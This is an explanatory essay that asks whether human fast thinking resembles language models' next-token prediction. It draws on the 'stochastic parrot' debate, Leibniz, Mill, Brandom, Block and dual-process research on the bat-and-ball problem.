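# Human Reasoning and Token Prediction: Is Fast Thinking a Form of Parroting?

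## Language models, fast and slow thinking, and how they came to be compared

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word in a text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Critics call the models parrots because, they argue, a program that has learned which words tend to follow which can write fluent sentences without understanding them. A common reply is that people are parrots too, or at least talk like parrots when they answer without thinking, repeat what a teacher told them or make small talk.

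The best-known short version of the reply came from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. On 4 December 2022, four days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he wrote on Twitter, "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u." "Stochastic" means random, or governed by probabilities, and the linguist Emily M. Bender had coined the phrase "stochastic parrot" for a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. In *You Are Not a Parrot*, a New York Magazine profile by Weil (2023), Bender complained that people make this move "ridiculously frequently". She said they want so badly to believe the models are intelligent that they compare the models with themselves, then lower their view of themselves until the models match it.

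Altman's post is too short to contain an argument. Taken literally, it applies to everything anyone has ever said. A narrower claim, that people do roughly what a language model does when they think fast, deserves more attention. Testing it requires knowing something about how language models produce text and what psychologists mean by fast thinking.

### How a language model writes

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word like "door" is usually a single token, while a rare surname may take three or four. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. In next-token prediction, the model uses the text so far to assign every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

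Suppose the text so far is "The children ran to the", and the model gives the next token these invented probabilities: "door" 0.5, "park" 0.3 and "beach" 0.2. (A real model would also give a tiny probability to every other token it has.) The program then picks one token at random, weighted by these probabilities, a step called sampling. Over a hundred runs, it would pick "door" about fifty times and "park" about thirty. If it picks "park", the program adds the word to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the token after "The children ran to the park", perhaps "and" 0.5, a full stop 0.4 and "while" 0.1. The program samples again, and the process repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the text.

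Each word the model chooses changes the odds for everything after it. If it had drawn "beach", words like "sand" and "swam" would have become more likely a sentence later. In this basic loop, the model cannot go back and replace a word that turned out badly, although it can write a correction later.

Whoever runs the model can also adjust how random the draw is. The usual setting is called temperature. For a temperature $T$, the program raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and then rescales the results so that they again add up to 1:

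$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the program squares each probability before rescaling, so "door" rises from 0.5 to about 0.66 and "beach" falls from 0.2 to about 0.11. At temperatures close to zero, it picks "door" almost every time. An operator can therefore turn down the randomness in "stochastic parrot", but the critics' complaint would still apply if every chatbot ran without it, because they object to where the probabilities come from.

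A language model's probabilities come from training. The model is a network with a very large number of adjustable values, often many billions. The training software feeds it real text and computes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. This quantity is also called surprisal. If the author wrote "park" and the model had given "park" a probability of 0.3, the penalty is about 1.2 (using natural logarithms). With a probability of 0.9, it would be about 0.1. The software then adjusts all the values slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. Large models go through this process for trillions of tokens. A model with only this training is called a base model.

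This training procedure scores a network on its probabilities, not on how it arrives at them. Given the text "38 × 7 =", a network could put most of the probability on 266 because it had stored that exact line from a web page or because it had learned a way to multiply. The penalty would be equally low in both cases, and an engineer could truthfully call either network a next-token predictor. That term describes the model's output and how it is scored in training, but not whether the model produces that output from remembered phrases, a method, or some mixture of the two. Much of the public debate treats the term as if it settled that question.

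### From base model to chatbot

Few people have used a base model. In early 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper showed readers one in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, a column in The Argument against the claim that AI only predicts the next word. Piper installed GPT-2, a small base model that OpenAI announced in 2019, on a laptop and typed "who was the president in 1880". GPT-2 continued the text instead of answering, inventing a president who resigned under fire and then won a seat in Congress in 1887. When Piper added "answer in iambic pentameter", the model continued from those words too, producing a story about a Mrs. Taylor and a letter of 1881. Claude, a current chatbot made by Anthropic, responded to the request with a poem whose meter was poor but whose first line named Rutherford B. Hayes, who was president that year.

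The demonstration combines two differences between these programs. GPT-2 is a base model, and it is also tiny and old, as Piper concedes. A much larger base model can often answer history questions if the user formats the page as a quiz with a few questions already answered, because an answer comes next on such a page. But base models of any size do not consistently treat a request as something to fulfill.

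The habit comes from post-training, which covers all the later training that changes how a base model responds. Developers first train the model on instructions paired with good responses, using the same next-token task as before. People then compare alternative answers to the same question. Developers typically train a second model to predict these preferences, and they adjust the language model so that answers of the preferred kind become more probable. Piper's column mentions accurate answers, satisfied users and refusals of certain requests among the aims. Finally, the model makes many attempts at tasks that a computer can check, such as a sum with a known result or a program that must pass a set of tests, and training strengthens whatever the model did in the successful attempts.

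Checkable tasks are also central to training reasoning models. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. Asked for 38 × 7, it might first write that 30 × 7 is 210, that 8 × 7 is 56, and that the two add up to 266. The model runs the same loop as before, but each step it writes joins the text from which it computes the next probabilities, so it can use 210 and 56 when it produces the final answer. The strongest chatbots of 2026 work this way, and their chains of thought are often long and often hidden from the user.

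Piper says that a chatbot is not simply a next-token predictor, and that nearly all the intelligent behaviour people see comes from the later training. A reader commenting on the column replied that language models are next-token predictors at every stage. The reader argued that fine-tuning only shifts the distribution of predictions, and that almost all of the information was already in the base model.

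The reader is right about the mechanics. A post-trained model still outputs a probability for every token, and a program still samples from them. But post-training changes what the probabilities mean. When a base model gives "park" 0.3, the number estimates how human writers would continue the text, and one could in principle check it against a large enough collection of human writing. After training on ratings and checked answers, no such collection exists to check against. A high probability now marks the kind of token that led to well-scored answers, which stretches the ordinary meaning of "predict" a long way. It is harder to say where the ability itself comes from, and neither Piper nor the reader offers a measurement. Their claims are also less opposed than they sound, since a model could get most of its knowledge from pretraining and most of its usefulness from post-training.

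Piper also argues, less persuasively, that chatbots must be able to do more than emit the likeliest word, because they can write grammatical text that is as surprising as possible when asked. But surprising text is likely to follow a request for it, so a good enough base model would produce it too. Piper partly concedes this, noting that whatever is good at finding likely words will also be good at finding unlikely ones.

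### Fast and slow thinking

Fast thinking is quick, nearly effortless, and makes little demand on working memory, the small store in which people hold things in mind while they use them. Someone who answers "How are you?" with "Fine, thanks" before giving it any thought is thinking fast. Slow thinking takes effort and loads working memory. To multiply 38 by 7 without pen or paper, most people have to work out 210, hold on to it, work out 56, and add the two, and they will probably lose the 210 if somebody interrupts. Psychologists also call fast and slow thinking System 1 and System 2, or Type 1 and Type 2.

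The comparison with language models is appealing because a model that answers at once, with no written steps, looks like a person who says "Fine, thanks", and a model that writes out a chain of thought looks like a person doing a sum aloud. These are resemblances in outward behaviour. The speed of an answer does not show what produced it, in a person or a program. An adult can know at once that 7 × 8 is 56 from a table memorised at school, and can recognise a stranger's irritation just as quickly without having memorised any such table.

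### How the comparison arose

People were comparing human talk to statistically generated text before there were capable chatbots. In 2017 the economist Robin Hanson, in *Better Babblers*, described writing as choosing each word to fit the ones before it, and said that most students learn little more than this from a course. In February 2019, days after OpenAI demonstrated GPT-2, Sarah Constantin published *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, about how normal GPT-2's output looks to a reader who skims. Hanson was writing mainly about people producing words and Constantin about people reading them, a difference that later retellings tend to leave out.

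Hanson was complaining about students and pundits, and Constantin was worried about inattentive readers; neither was defending language models. People began to use the comparison differently after Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published the paper on stochastic parrots in 2021. By December 2022, when Altman posted, defenders of language models were answering critics by observing that people often babble.

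Bender still objects to the comparison, on moral as well as factual grounds. Bender's 2025 lecture slides phrase the challenge as "how do I know that you're not just a stochastic parrot?" and immediately follow it with definitions of dehumanization, the treatment of people as less than human. In a lecture on 10 February 2026, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, Bender listed ways in which the AI field dehumanizes people, starting with the "computational metaphor", the habit of describing minds as computers and computers as minds. A moral objection does not show that the comparison is false, since telling people that they mostly repeat what they have heard could be both rude and correct. But it is relevant to who should bear the burden of proof, and to which uses of the comparison are acceptable if it is true.

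The dispute picked up again in 2026. Piper's column was a reply to a June 2025 article in The Atlantic, in which Tyler Austin Harper wrote that language models produce text by making statistically informed guesses about words, not by thinking. Later in February, the blogger Scott Alexander addressed the objections of Piper's commenters in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, which uses theories of the brain to support the "so are you" reply. Bender and Mitchell each published an update on the parrot phrase that year. By October, Salvaggio (2026) was calling the parrot an "increasingly contested analogy" in *🎯🦜*, a close reading of the 2021 paper.

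Much of the argument makes no progress because it conflates three questions: whether fast thinking is a form of parroting, whether language models parrot, and, if fast thinking and language models are alike, how people should judge the models and how far they should rely on what the models write. Answering yes to one doesn't settle the others. People might parrot much of the time while the models do something else, or the reverse. Even a close likeness could be a reason to think better of the models or a reason to trust hasty people less, and nothing in Altman's post indicates which he meant. The first two questions also depend on what counts as parroting, and Bender and many of her opponents use the word for different failings.

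## What it is to say words without understanding them

A tourist in Budapest wants to know where the station is, so she reads "Hol van az állomás?" from a phrase book to someone who might tell her. She couldn't change the sentence to ask when the station closes, and if a misprint had given her the Hungarian for "Where is the hospital?" she would have read that out just as confidently. A chatbot may give correct directions in Hungarian, reword them on request and correct a user who has mixed up two stations, but on Bender's view it still doesn't mean to tell anybody anything.

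People use "parroting" for both failings. In the ability sense, parroting means saying something learned without being able to draw its consequences, apply it to new cases or correct it. In the intent sense, it means producing words that express no intention to communicate and have no connection to the things they are about. The tourist parrots only in the ability sense, while the chatbot, if it parrots at all, does so in the intent sense.

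In disputes over language models, people often answer one charge of parroting with evidence about the other. Solving a problem that nobody has set before is strong evidence that a model isn't parroting in the ability sense, but no number of solved problems would show that it meant to tell anyone anything. The reply that people are parrots too is plausible for the ability sense, since everyone has repeated things they couldn't explain. It is much less plausible for the intent sense, because even a thoughtless "Fine, thanks" is addressed to somebody.

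### Blind thoughts and dead beliefs

The complaint that people talk like parrots is centuries older than language models. Leibniz used the French word *psittacisme*, from the Latin for parrot, in *New Essays on Human Understanding*, a reply to John Locke written around 1704. He was trying to explain the behavior of a drunkard Locke had described. The man sees that drink is ruining his health and finances, admits that sobriety is better, and resolves between bouts to stop, but still goes to the tavern at his usual hour.

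According to Leibniz, the man's thoughts about his health are mostly "blind thoughts", words he uses without feeling or picturing what they mean, like someone who does geometry by algebra without looking at the figures. His craving is more vivid than these words, so he gives in to it. Leibniz calls this kind of reasoning "a kind of parroting", and he sees it too in people who profess to believe in an afterlife but are content to live for this life.

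But the drunkard could probably explain well what drink is doing to him. Leibniz says that people in this state have the ideas in their minds but don't take the trouble to think them through. The drunkard therefore has the ability but isn't using it, so he doesn't parrot in the ability sense, even though he is the kind of person Leibniz had in mind.

An earlier paper by Leibniz, *Meditations on Knowledge, Truth and Ideas* (1684), comes closer to the ability sense. Leibniz's example is the chiliagon, a polygon with a thousand equal sides. Someone thinking about a chiliagon uses the words "side", "equality" and "thousand" without stopping to consider what they mean, "knowing or believing" that they could explain them if necessary. Leibniz believed people think this way in arithmetic, algebra and nearly everywhere else, because nobody can hold all the parts of a complex notion in mind at once.

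The trouble comes when someone believes they have the explanation and doesn't. Leibniz's favourite case was "the fastest motion", a phrase that seems perfectly clear. Imagine a wheel turning with the fastest motion there could be, and lengthen one spoke so that it sticks out beyond the rim. The tip of the spoke travels round a larger circle in the same time, so it moves faster than the rim, and the rim's motion wasn't the fastest after all. (The example has aged in an instructive way. Physicists now hold that nothing outruns light, and that no wheel could be rigid enough to behave as Leibniz imagined. His refutation depended on an unexamined notion of its own.)

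Two people can therefore say the same sentence with equally little in mind, even if only one of them could explain it when asked. The ability sense of parroting is about whether a speaker could give that explanation.

Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), described how a whole society can lose the explanation. Doctrines that ought to make a deep impression can stay in the mind as "dead beliefs", without touching imagination, feelings or understanding. His main example was the Christians of his own day. They sincerely professed that they should love their neighbours as themselves and take no thought for tomorrow, but they copied the respectable people around them in deciding how far to act on these beliefs. Mill blamed the lack of argument. When nobody disputes a doctrine, its believers stop needing their reasons and forget them. In time they may also forget what the doctrine meant and keep only a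 few phrases they know by rote. They are then worse off than the drunkard, who could recover the meaning of his words by making an effort.

### A parrot that says "red"

The American philosopher Robert Brandom likes to introduce his theory of language with a question about a parrot that reliably squawks "that's red" whenever it sees something red. How does the parrot differ from a person who makes the same noise on the same occasions? Wanderer quotes Brandom's question at the start of *Parrots*, a chapter on his work.

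Brandom argues that a person who calls something "red" understands the word because they can use it in reasoning. They can infer that a red thing is coloured, that a scarlet thing is red, and that a thing that is red all over isn't green. A parrot that says "red" whenever it sees something red makes none of these inferences, though it may respond just as reliably. Brandom points out that iron also responds reliably to its surroundings, by rusting when the air is damp, and nobody thinks the iron knows that the air is damp. He distinguishes sentience, which is awareness of one's surroundings, from sapience, which is the use of concepts.

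A language model's defects are nearly the opposite of this parrot's. The parrot responds reliably to red things but makes no inferences about them. A language model trained only on text will readily write that scarlet things are red and that red things are coloured, but it has never seen anything scarlet or red. If inferences like these give "red" its content, a language model is in a much better position than the parrot to understand the word.

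A London Review of Books review of Brandom's *Articulating Reasons* describes him as looking for a single all-or-nothing feature that separates people from thermostats and parrots. That standard is awkward for judging a student or a program. A small child may know that red things are coloured but not that crimson things are red, and people reason well about some subjects and recite in others. It makes more sense to treat parroting in the ability sense as a matter of degree, and to judge it one topic at a time.

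### A test for understanding why

The philosopher Alison Hills has a list of abilities that can serve as a test. She drew it up in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) to explain what is missing when someone accepts on a friend's word that eating meat is wrong. Such a person might know that it is wrong without understanding why. On Hills's account, someone who understands why *p* is true, where *q* is the reason, can in the right circumstances do all of these:

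- follow another person's explanation of why *p*
- explain why *p* in their own words
- conclude that *p* from the information that *q*
- conclude that *p′* from the information that *q′*, where these resemble *p* and *q* but are not the same
- give *q* as the explanation when told that *p*
- give *q′* as the explanation when told that *p′*

Suppose *p* is that ice floats on water, and *q* is that ice is less dense than water. A pupil who has memorised the sentence "Ice floats because it is less dense than water" can give *q* when asked about *p*, and can probably get from *q* to *p*. With a few synonyms, the pupil may even seem to explain it in their own words. The items with primes are harder to fake because they call for transfer, which means applying what one has learned to a problem that looks different from the earlier ones. For example, the pupil might be told that cooking oil is less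 dense than water and asked what will happen when someone pours it into water. Or a pupil who has always heard that steel sinks might be told that a steel nail floats in mercury and asked to explain why.

Hills's list doesn't include noticing mistakes, but Leibniz's example of the fastest motion suggests that it should. If the teacher says that ice floats because it is cold, a pupil who understands should object, perhaps by pointing out that a cold nail still sinks.

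Philosophers disagree about whether abilities like these constitute understanding or only usually accompany it. The test is useful either way, but a shy or exhausted pupil can understand and still fail, which is why Hills says "in the right circumstances". Anyone can also pass without understanding, by memorising the answers to the questions the examiner happens to ask.

### Words without anyone behind them

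The intent sense comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). Its argument begins with how people understand each other. Speakers want to convey something, share some common ground with their listeners, and keep track of what the listeners know and think. Whatever they are reading, readers likewise automatically build a partial picture of who the absent author is and what they meant.

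The paper reprints a passage by GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. Asked about a Russian mercenary group, GPT-3 produced a long military career for the group's leader, with dates, postings and a seat in parliament. The passage reads as if someone had researched him. Bender and colleagues argue that readers supply the coherence and meaning themselves, because the model produces text with no communicative intent, no model of the world and no model of the reader's state of mind. They conclude that a language model stitches together forms from its training data according to how they combine, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot".

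The same paper also argues, a few pages earlier, that language models had no ability to understand language, although they were then setting records on tests of it. One reason it gives is that when researchers altered the tests to remove accidental clues, they found that the models had been relying on those clues. This is evidence about particular models on particular tests, and later models could overturn it by doing well without the clues. The other reason is that the training data contain only the forms of language and never their meanings. This is an argument about grounding, and it would apply however well the models scored. Readers who remember the paper as making one claim can easily think that high scores have refuted all of it, or none of it.

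Parts of the "stochastic parrot" definition are empirical hypotheses. Researchers can look inside a network for a model of the world, and they can check whether its text changes sensibly when the reader is a child or an expert. The word "haphazardly" can also be tested, and it is the weakest part of the definition, since a procedure that yields coherent paragraphs is not haphazard in any ordinary sense. The paper, however, presents the absence of communicative intent as something that must be true, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener and the machine has no ability to share them. An experiment would bear on that claim only if people first agreed on what would count as a machine intending something.

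Salvaggio accepts much of the definition but doubts this step, because a great deal of the training text was written by people sharing thoughts with listeners. Salvaggio answers on the paper's behalf that the training text preserves the form of their communication but not the intention behind it. Salvaggio is more troubled by the claim that generated text rests on no model of the reader, because developers now use human ratings to fit a model's text to an imagined reader. In 2021 the phrase "stochastic parrot" described systems such as GPT-3, which had no such training. Mitchell's own update of March 2026 has a title denying that AI is a stochastic parrot, and the original definition was indeed about language models, a narrower class than AI.

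A footnote in the 2021 paper offers a practical test for distinguishing communicative intent from a program merely steering its output toward a topic or style. The test is whether the system, or the organisation deploying it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. This is worth asking about any chatbot, but the answer is a poor guide to intent. A company could accept legal liability for its chatbot's answers tomorrow, and the model would still produce the same words in the same way. A novelist intends to communicate but is not accountable for the truth of the plot.

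### Copying, recombining and being wrong

Exact copying is neither necessary nor sufficient for parroting in either sense. A judge who reads out a statute word for word may understand every clause and intend the court to act on it. A student who rewrites an encyclopedia entry with a thesaurus may produce entirely new sentences and still be unable to answer any questions about the entry.

People can recombine phrases they understand, so stitching forms together, as in the 2021 definition, does not by itself show a lack of understanding. A solicitor who drafts a lease mostly from stock clauses knows what each clause does, which ones conflict and what to change if the tenant keeps a dog. We would need to ask questions about the lease, rather than count its borrowed phrases, to tell the solicitor from someone who had pasted in the clauses without understanding them.

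Parroting is also different from being wrong. Millions of people can say that E = mc², which is true, but can do nothing further with it. Someone who believes that heavy stones fall faster than light ones is wrong but may understand the belief well. Galileo argued against this belief by imagining a light stone tied to a heavy one. The light stone should hold the heavy one back, yet the pair weighs more than the heavy stone alone and so should fall faster. A believer who sees the difficulty and starts to worry is reasoning with the belief, which a parroting speaker can't do. A false statement from a language model is therefore weak evidence of parroting by itself. We can learn more by pointing out a consequence that conflicts with the statement and seeing how the model responds.

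### Hard cases

When a child chants the seven times table with the rest of the class, whether the child is parroting in the ability sense depends on what else the child can do with "seven eights are fifty-six". One test is whether the child can say how many pencils there are in seven boxes of eight, and another is whether the child can get to seven nines by adding another seven. Many children can do one and not yet the other. Parroting in the intent sense has two parts: the speaker doesn't intend to communicate, and the words aren't connected to their subject. The first part is true of the class, because the teacher already knows the table and nobody is trying to tell anyone anything. It would also be true of a class of mathematicians chanting the table, but their words would be connected to the subject, so the first part can be present without the second.

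An actor playing Macbeth who says "I have done the deed" is not confessing. The actor understands the line, so this is not parroting in the ability sense. The actor doesn't intend to tell anyone about a murder but does intend to convey a story, and Shakespeare intended something by the line too. An opera singer who has learned a Czech role by sound also intends to convey a story, but might not be able to explain one sentence of the part. These cases show that the intent sense needs to specify whose intention matters and what they must intend to do. Salvaggio makes a related point about chatbots, reading their text as mediating the intent of the company that built the model.

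The most difficult case for the ability sense is a machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). In his example, programmers list every possible typed conversation of up to an hour, keep only those in which one side's remarks are all sensible, and store them in the machine. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on for an hour. It would give a sensible answer to any question from Hills's list. Block held that the machine has the intelligence of a toaster, and that whatever intelligence it displays belongs to the programmers.

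If we judge the machine only by its answers, it isn't parroting in the ability sense. That seems wrong. The natural fix is to require that an ability come from something more general than a stored reply to each question, but then no conversation, however good, can strictly prove understanding.

This matters less in practice than it seems to, because nobody could build the machine. If an hour's conversation had only a hundred branching points, with ten sensible continuations at each, the machine would have to store 10¹⁰⁰ conversations. The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A real person or program therefore has to answer most questions using something more compact than a list of answers, though it can still store answers to common ones. So good replies to many questions the speaker can't have met before are much stronger evidence of understanding than a good reply to a familiar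 question, even though the replies might look equally impressive.

### When blind symbols are better

A student solving 3*x* + 5 = 20 subtracts 5, divides by 3 and writes *x* = 5 without thinking about what *x* might be. Every equation on the worksheet is new, and the student gets them all right. This is blind thought in Leibniz's sense, but it is too early to call it parroting in the ability sense, since the student is applying a method to new cases. An equation such as *x*² = 3*x* may settle whether the student is parroting. A student who only knows the moves will divide both sides by *x*, write *x* = 3 and miss the other solution, *x* = 0, while one who can ask what dividing by *x* assumes will see that it isn't allowed when *x* is zero.

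Even that student should work blindly most of the time. Thinking about the meaning of every line would be slow and would use up the working memory needed for the next one. Sometimes the symbols also reveal more than the thing they stand for. Oliveri makes this point with the equation of a circle in *Imaginative Animals* (2021), a study of Leibniz's theory of knowledge. Anyone can work out from *x*² + *y*² = 25, without picturing a circle, that the circle passes through the point (3, 4), which is hard to tell with confidence from a drawing.

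In *The True Method*, Leibniz also valued symbols because people can test a result on paper without going back to the things the symbols stand for. Casting out nines, an old check on multiplication, is one such test. To check that 38 × 7 = 266, you add the digits of each number until one digit is left. 38 gives 11 and then 2, and 7 stays as it is. Multiplying 2 by 7 gives 14, which reduces to 5. The digits of 266 also add up to 14, which reduces to 5, so the answer passes. A child can do this with no idea why it works. The check catches most slips, but the wrong answer 626 would also pass.

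Leibniz even recommended blind thinking as a way for drunkards to stay sober. Nobody can keep the reasons for sobriety vividly in mind every evening, so he advised people to think the question through once, make a rule of the result, and follow the rule later even when they hold it only as a blind thought. At the tavern door, a man might have nothing in his head but the words "I don't drink". Reciting them would still help him, because he did the thinking earlier and acts on the words now.

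Blind symbol use is reliable when someone has checked the rules and there is some way to catch errors. Arithmetic meets both conditions. Leibniz hoped to find symbols that would allow tests in every subject as simple as adding up the digits of a number, because he had seen many clever people offer proofs in metaphysics, law and medicine that nobody could check. He never found them, and there is still no test that simple for a fluent paragraph about medicine.

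## Whether fast thinking is habit or skill

Psychologists use the term "fast thinking" broadly, and whether it is parroting depends on how much the term covers. A man who mutters "I don't drink" at the tavern door is thinking fast, and he is reciting a sentence he settled on long ago. A chess master who glances at a stranger's game and sees that Black has a losing position is also thinking fast, but he has probably never seen that position before.

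### What defines fast thinking

Dual-process theories divide human thinking into two types. One list published in 2004 had 23 such theories. Evans and Stanovich (2013), two of the theorists, tried to clarify them in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* by separating the few features that define each type of thinking from the many that usually accompany it.

| | Fast thinking (Type 1) | Slow thinking (Type 2) |
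|---|---|---|
| Defining | Autonomous; does not require working memory | Requires working memory; allows people to reason about what they merely suppose |
| Typical | Fast, nonconscious, associative, biased, unrelated to cognitive ability | Slow, conscious, rule-based, correct by the usual standards, better in people of higher cognitive ability |

A process is autonomous if it runs whenever its trigger appears, whether or not the person wants it to. An adult who sees the word "door" can't help reading it. In slow thinking, by contrast, people use working memory to keep a supposition separate from their beliefs while they work out what would follow from it.

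Speed and error are both typical of fast thinking, but neither defines it. Someone can work through a set of rules hurriedly and carelessly, and Evans and Stanovich would still count that as Type 2, or slow, thinking. They describe the belief that fast thinking produces all the bad answers and slow thinking all the good ones as perhaps the most persistent fallacy about their field. On their account, fast thinking does well in a "benign" environment, one that offers useful cues the person has practised on and contains nobody trying to exploit that person. It does badly where those cues are missing, or where somebody has arranged them for profit, as supermarkets do with their floor plans.

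Fast thinking is also defined loosely, as more or less everything that doesn't fit the fairly exact description of slow thinking. Evans and Stanovich include emotional regulation, inborn mechanisms, unconscious learning, overlearned associations and rules practised until they become automatic. Both have stopped using the name "System 1" because it suggests that one system in the brain does all this. Repeating a stock phrase would be just one of these many different processes.

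Their case for keeping two types at all rests on evidence such as how people judge this argument: no addictive things are inexpensive; some cigarettes are inexpensive; therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes. The argument is invalid, since the premises allow for cigarettes being the only addictive things. But the conclusion is true, and 71% of participants in a set of 1983 experiments accepted the argument as valid. Only 10% accepted an argument of the same form whose conclusion was that some millionaires are not rich people. When experimenters hurry people or give them something else to remember, belief affects their answers more and logic affects them less. If these conditions only made the task harder, people should guess more, and both effects should shrink. The increased effect of belief suggests that the conditions disrupt one kind of thinking but not another.

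### The bat and the ball

The best-known test of fast thinking is an arithmetic problem. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together. If the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, what is the price of the ball?

The answer that comes to most people is 10 cents. If the ball cost 10 cents, though, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. Writing $b$ for the price of the ball in dollars gives

$$b + (b + 1.00) = 1.10, \quad \text{so} \quad 2b = 0.10 \quad \text{and} \quad b = 0.05.$$

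The ball costs 5 cents. Following the solution takes only a little algebra, yet most people get the problem wrong. *Does the Cognitive Reflection Test Work with Chinese College Students?* cites accuracy rates from earlier research, including 32% in a meta-analysis and about 18% to 27% in three more recent studies.

The usual explanation is substitution, in which a person facing a hard question answers an easier one without noticing. Here the easier question is what the ball costs if the bat costs $1.00. According to *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times*, people presumably focus on the numbers, split 110 cents into 100 and 10, and overlook the words "more than". Participants in the same study also answered a question for which this shortcut works. A magazine and a banana cost 290 cents together and the magazine costs 200, so the banana costs 90.

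Meyer and Frederick (2023), in *The formation and revision of intuitions*, reported 59 studies with 72,310 participants and found that many people kept their wrong answer even when the researchers showed them simple arithmetic that contradicted it. In *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, a summary of the work, the cognitive scientist Nick Byrd notes that nearly half of the online participants stuck to 10 cents after being told outright that it was wrong. Meyer and Frederick call these people "hopeless". Their results cast doubt on the view that people would correct their mistakes if they only started thinking slowly.

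### Answering twice

On the classic account, which Evans and Stanovich also hold, fast thinking supplies a default answer and slow thinking may then replace it. The account predicts that someone who answers "5 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem first thought of 10 cents and then corrected it. For a long time there was little evidence for this. *Slower is not always better* found that right answers to the problem took longer than the tempting wrong one, as the account predicts. But a person may take longer because they started working out the answer at once, without ever being tempted.

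In *Fast logic?*, Bence Bago and Wim De Neys (2017) studied people's first answers directly, using two-response experiments. Participants in such an experiment give the first answer that comes to mind, then see the same problem again and take as long as they like over a final answer. It is difficult to make sure that the first answer comes from fast thinking, so Bago and De Neys ran four experiments with different participants. In one they simply asked for a quick answer, in another they set a tight deadline, in a third they gave participants a second task that loaded working memory, and in the last they combined the deadline with the load.

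Some of the problems asked whether an argument was valid. Others were like this one: at an event with 5 professional boxers and 995 IT technicians, is a guest described as strong more likely to be a boxer or a technician? The description fits the stereotype of a boxer, but the much larger number of technicians favors the other answer.

People often gave the right answer first, quickly and with high confidence, even though the stereotype or their beliefs favored a wrong one. If slow thinking had produced these answers, they should have become rarer as the restrictions tightened, but the results hardly changed across experiments.

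In *The Smart System 1*, Bago and De Neys (2019) ran seven studies on the bat-and-ball problem, the main example for the classic account. Many of the people who ended up with the correct answer, 5 cents, had already given it under time pressure and mental load. De Neys (2023) reviewed this and similar work in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* and concluded that people who ended up with the right answer had, more often than not, given it at the first attempt, and that deliberation correcting a wrong answer was the exception.

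Fast thinking can be wrong most of the time even if most right answers come from it. Suppose 100 people try the problem and 25 reach the right answer, 5 cents. Of those 25, 15 said it immediately and 10 corrected a wrong first answer after thinking longer. If nobody abandoned a right answer, 60% of the right answers were right from the start, but the first answer was still wrong for 85 of the 100 people. (These numbers are invented, though 25 is a realistic score.)

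*The smart intuitor* found that cognitive capacity correlated at 0.44 with getting these problems right at first and at only 0.22 with correcting a wrong first answer. Squaring these correlations shows that capacity accounts for about 19% of the variation in the first and 5% in the second. Clever people seem to differ from others more in how often their first answer is right than in how well they catch their mistakes.

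There are serious doubts about how far to take this. No experiment can guarantee that participants did no slow thinking in the few seconds allowed, and De Neys concedes that the theory has no cutoff in seconds between intuition and deliberation. Meyer and Frederick reassess the evidence for intuitive solutions in an appendix and remain unconvinced that most right answers are intuitive. Byrd says the two camps agree that some people answer correctly without reflecting but disagree about how many do and how. In his own research, where people thought aloud as they worked, the rate of right but unreflective answers ranged from about 20% to about 80% depending on the problem, with the higher rates on the bat and ball problem.

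People can also get "5 cents" quickly simply because they have seen the puzzle before. *Upon Repeated Reflection* tested workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, many of whom had seen the question in earlier studies. One version of the problem asked for the price of the bat instead of the ball, so a remembered answer would be wrong. Answers that gave the price of the ball came much faster than answers that gave the price of the bat. Someone who quickly gives the price of the ball when asked about the bat comes as close to parroting, in the ability sense, as anyone in this literature.

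In three studies with about 300 participants, Beauvais (2024), in *System 2 and Cognitive transparency*, asked people to justify their answers. In two of the three tasks, people justified right answers better when they had answered slowly than when they had answered quickly. Some fast right answers may rest on less understanding than slow ones. Or people may have the understanding but need slow thinking to put it into words, as they may when explaining a point of grammar in their first language.

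### Competing intuitions

De Neys thinks the classic account also has a logical problem. In that account, slow thinking starts when the fast answer conflicts with a better one. But if only slow thinking can find the better answer, it must already be running for the conflict to be detected, so the account doesn't explain what started it. Adding a third system to monitor the other two doesn't help, because it would also need the slow answer for comparison. Running fast and slow thinking together all the time would avoid the problem, but would waste the effort that fast thinking is meant to save.

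His solution is to let fast thinking produce both answers. Each intuition has a strength between 0 and 1, and uncertainty depends on how close the two strengths are:

$$U = 1 - |I_1 - I_2|$$

Slow thinking starts when uncertainty, $U$, rises above a threshold and stops when it falls back below it. With a threshold of 0.7, three people could respond differently to the bat-and-ball problem. Anna feels a pull of 0.8 toward 10 cents and 0.3 toward 5 cents. Her uncertainty is 0.5, so she says "10 cents", perhaps with slight unease. Ben's pulls are 0.8 and 0.7, so his uncertainty is 0.9 and he stops to think. If thinking weakens his pull toward 10 cents to 0.3, his uncertainty drops to 0.6 and he settles on 5 cents. Carla's pulls are 0.2 toward 10 cents and 0.9 toward 5 cents, so she answers correctly straight away.

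Some evidence supports Anna's unease. People who give the tempting wrong answer to such problems tend to be slower and less confident than they are on versions without a trap, though some studies have failed to find this. The strengths of the intuitions are much harder to measure. De Neys offers the formula as one possible way of writing the idea, and it will remain more an illustration than a calculation until somebody can measure an intuition's strength separately from the answer it leads to.

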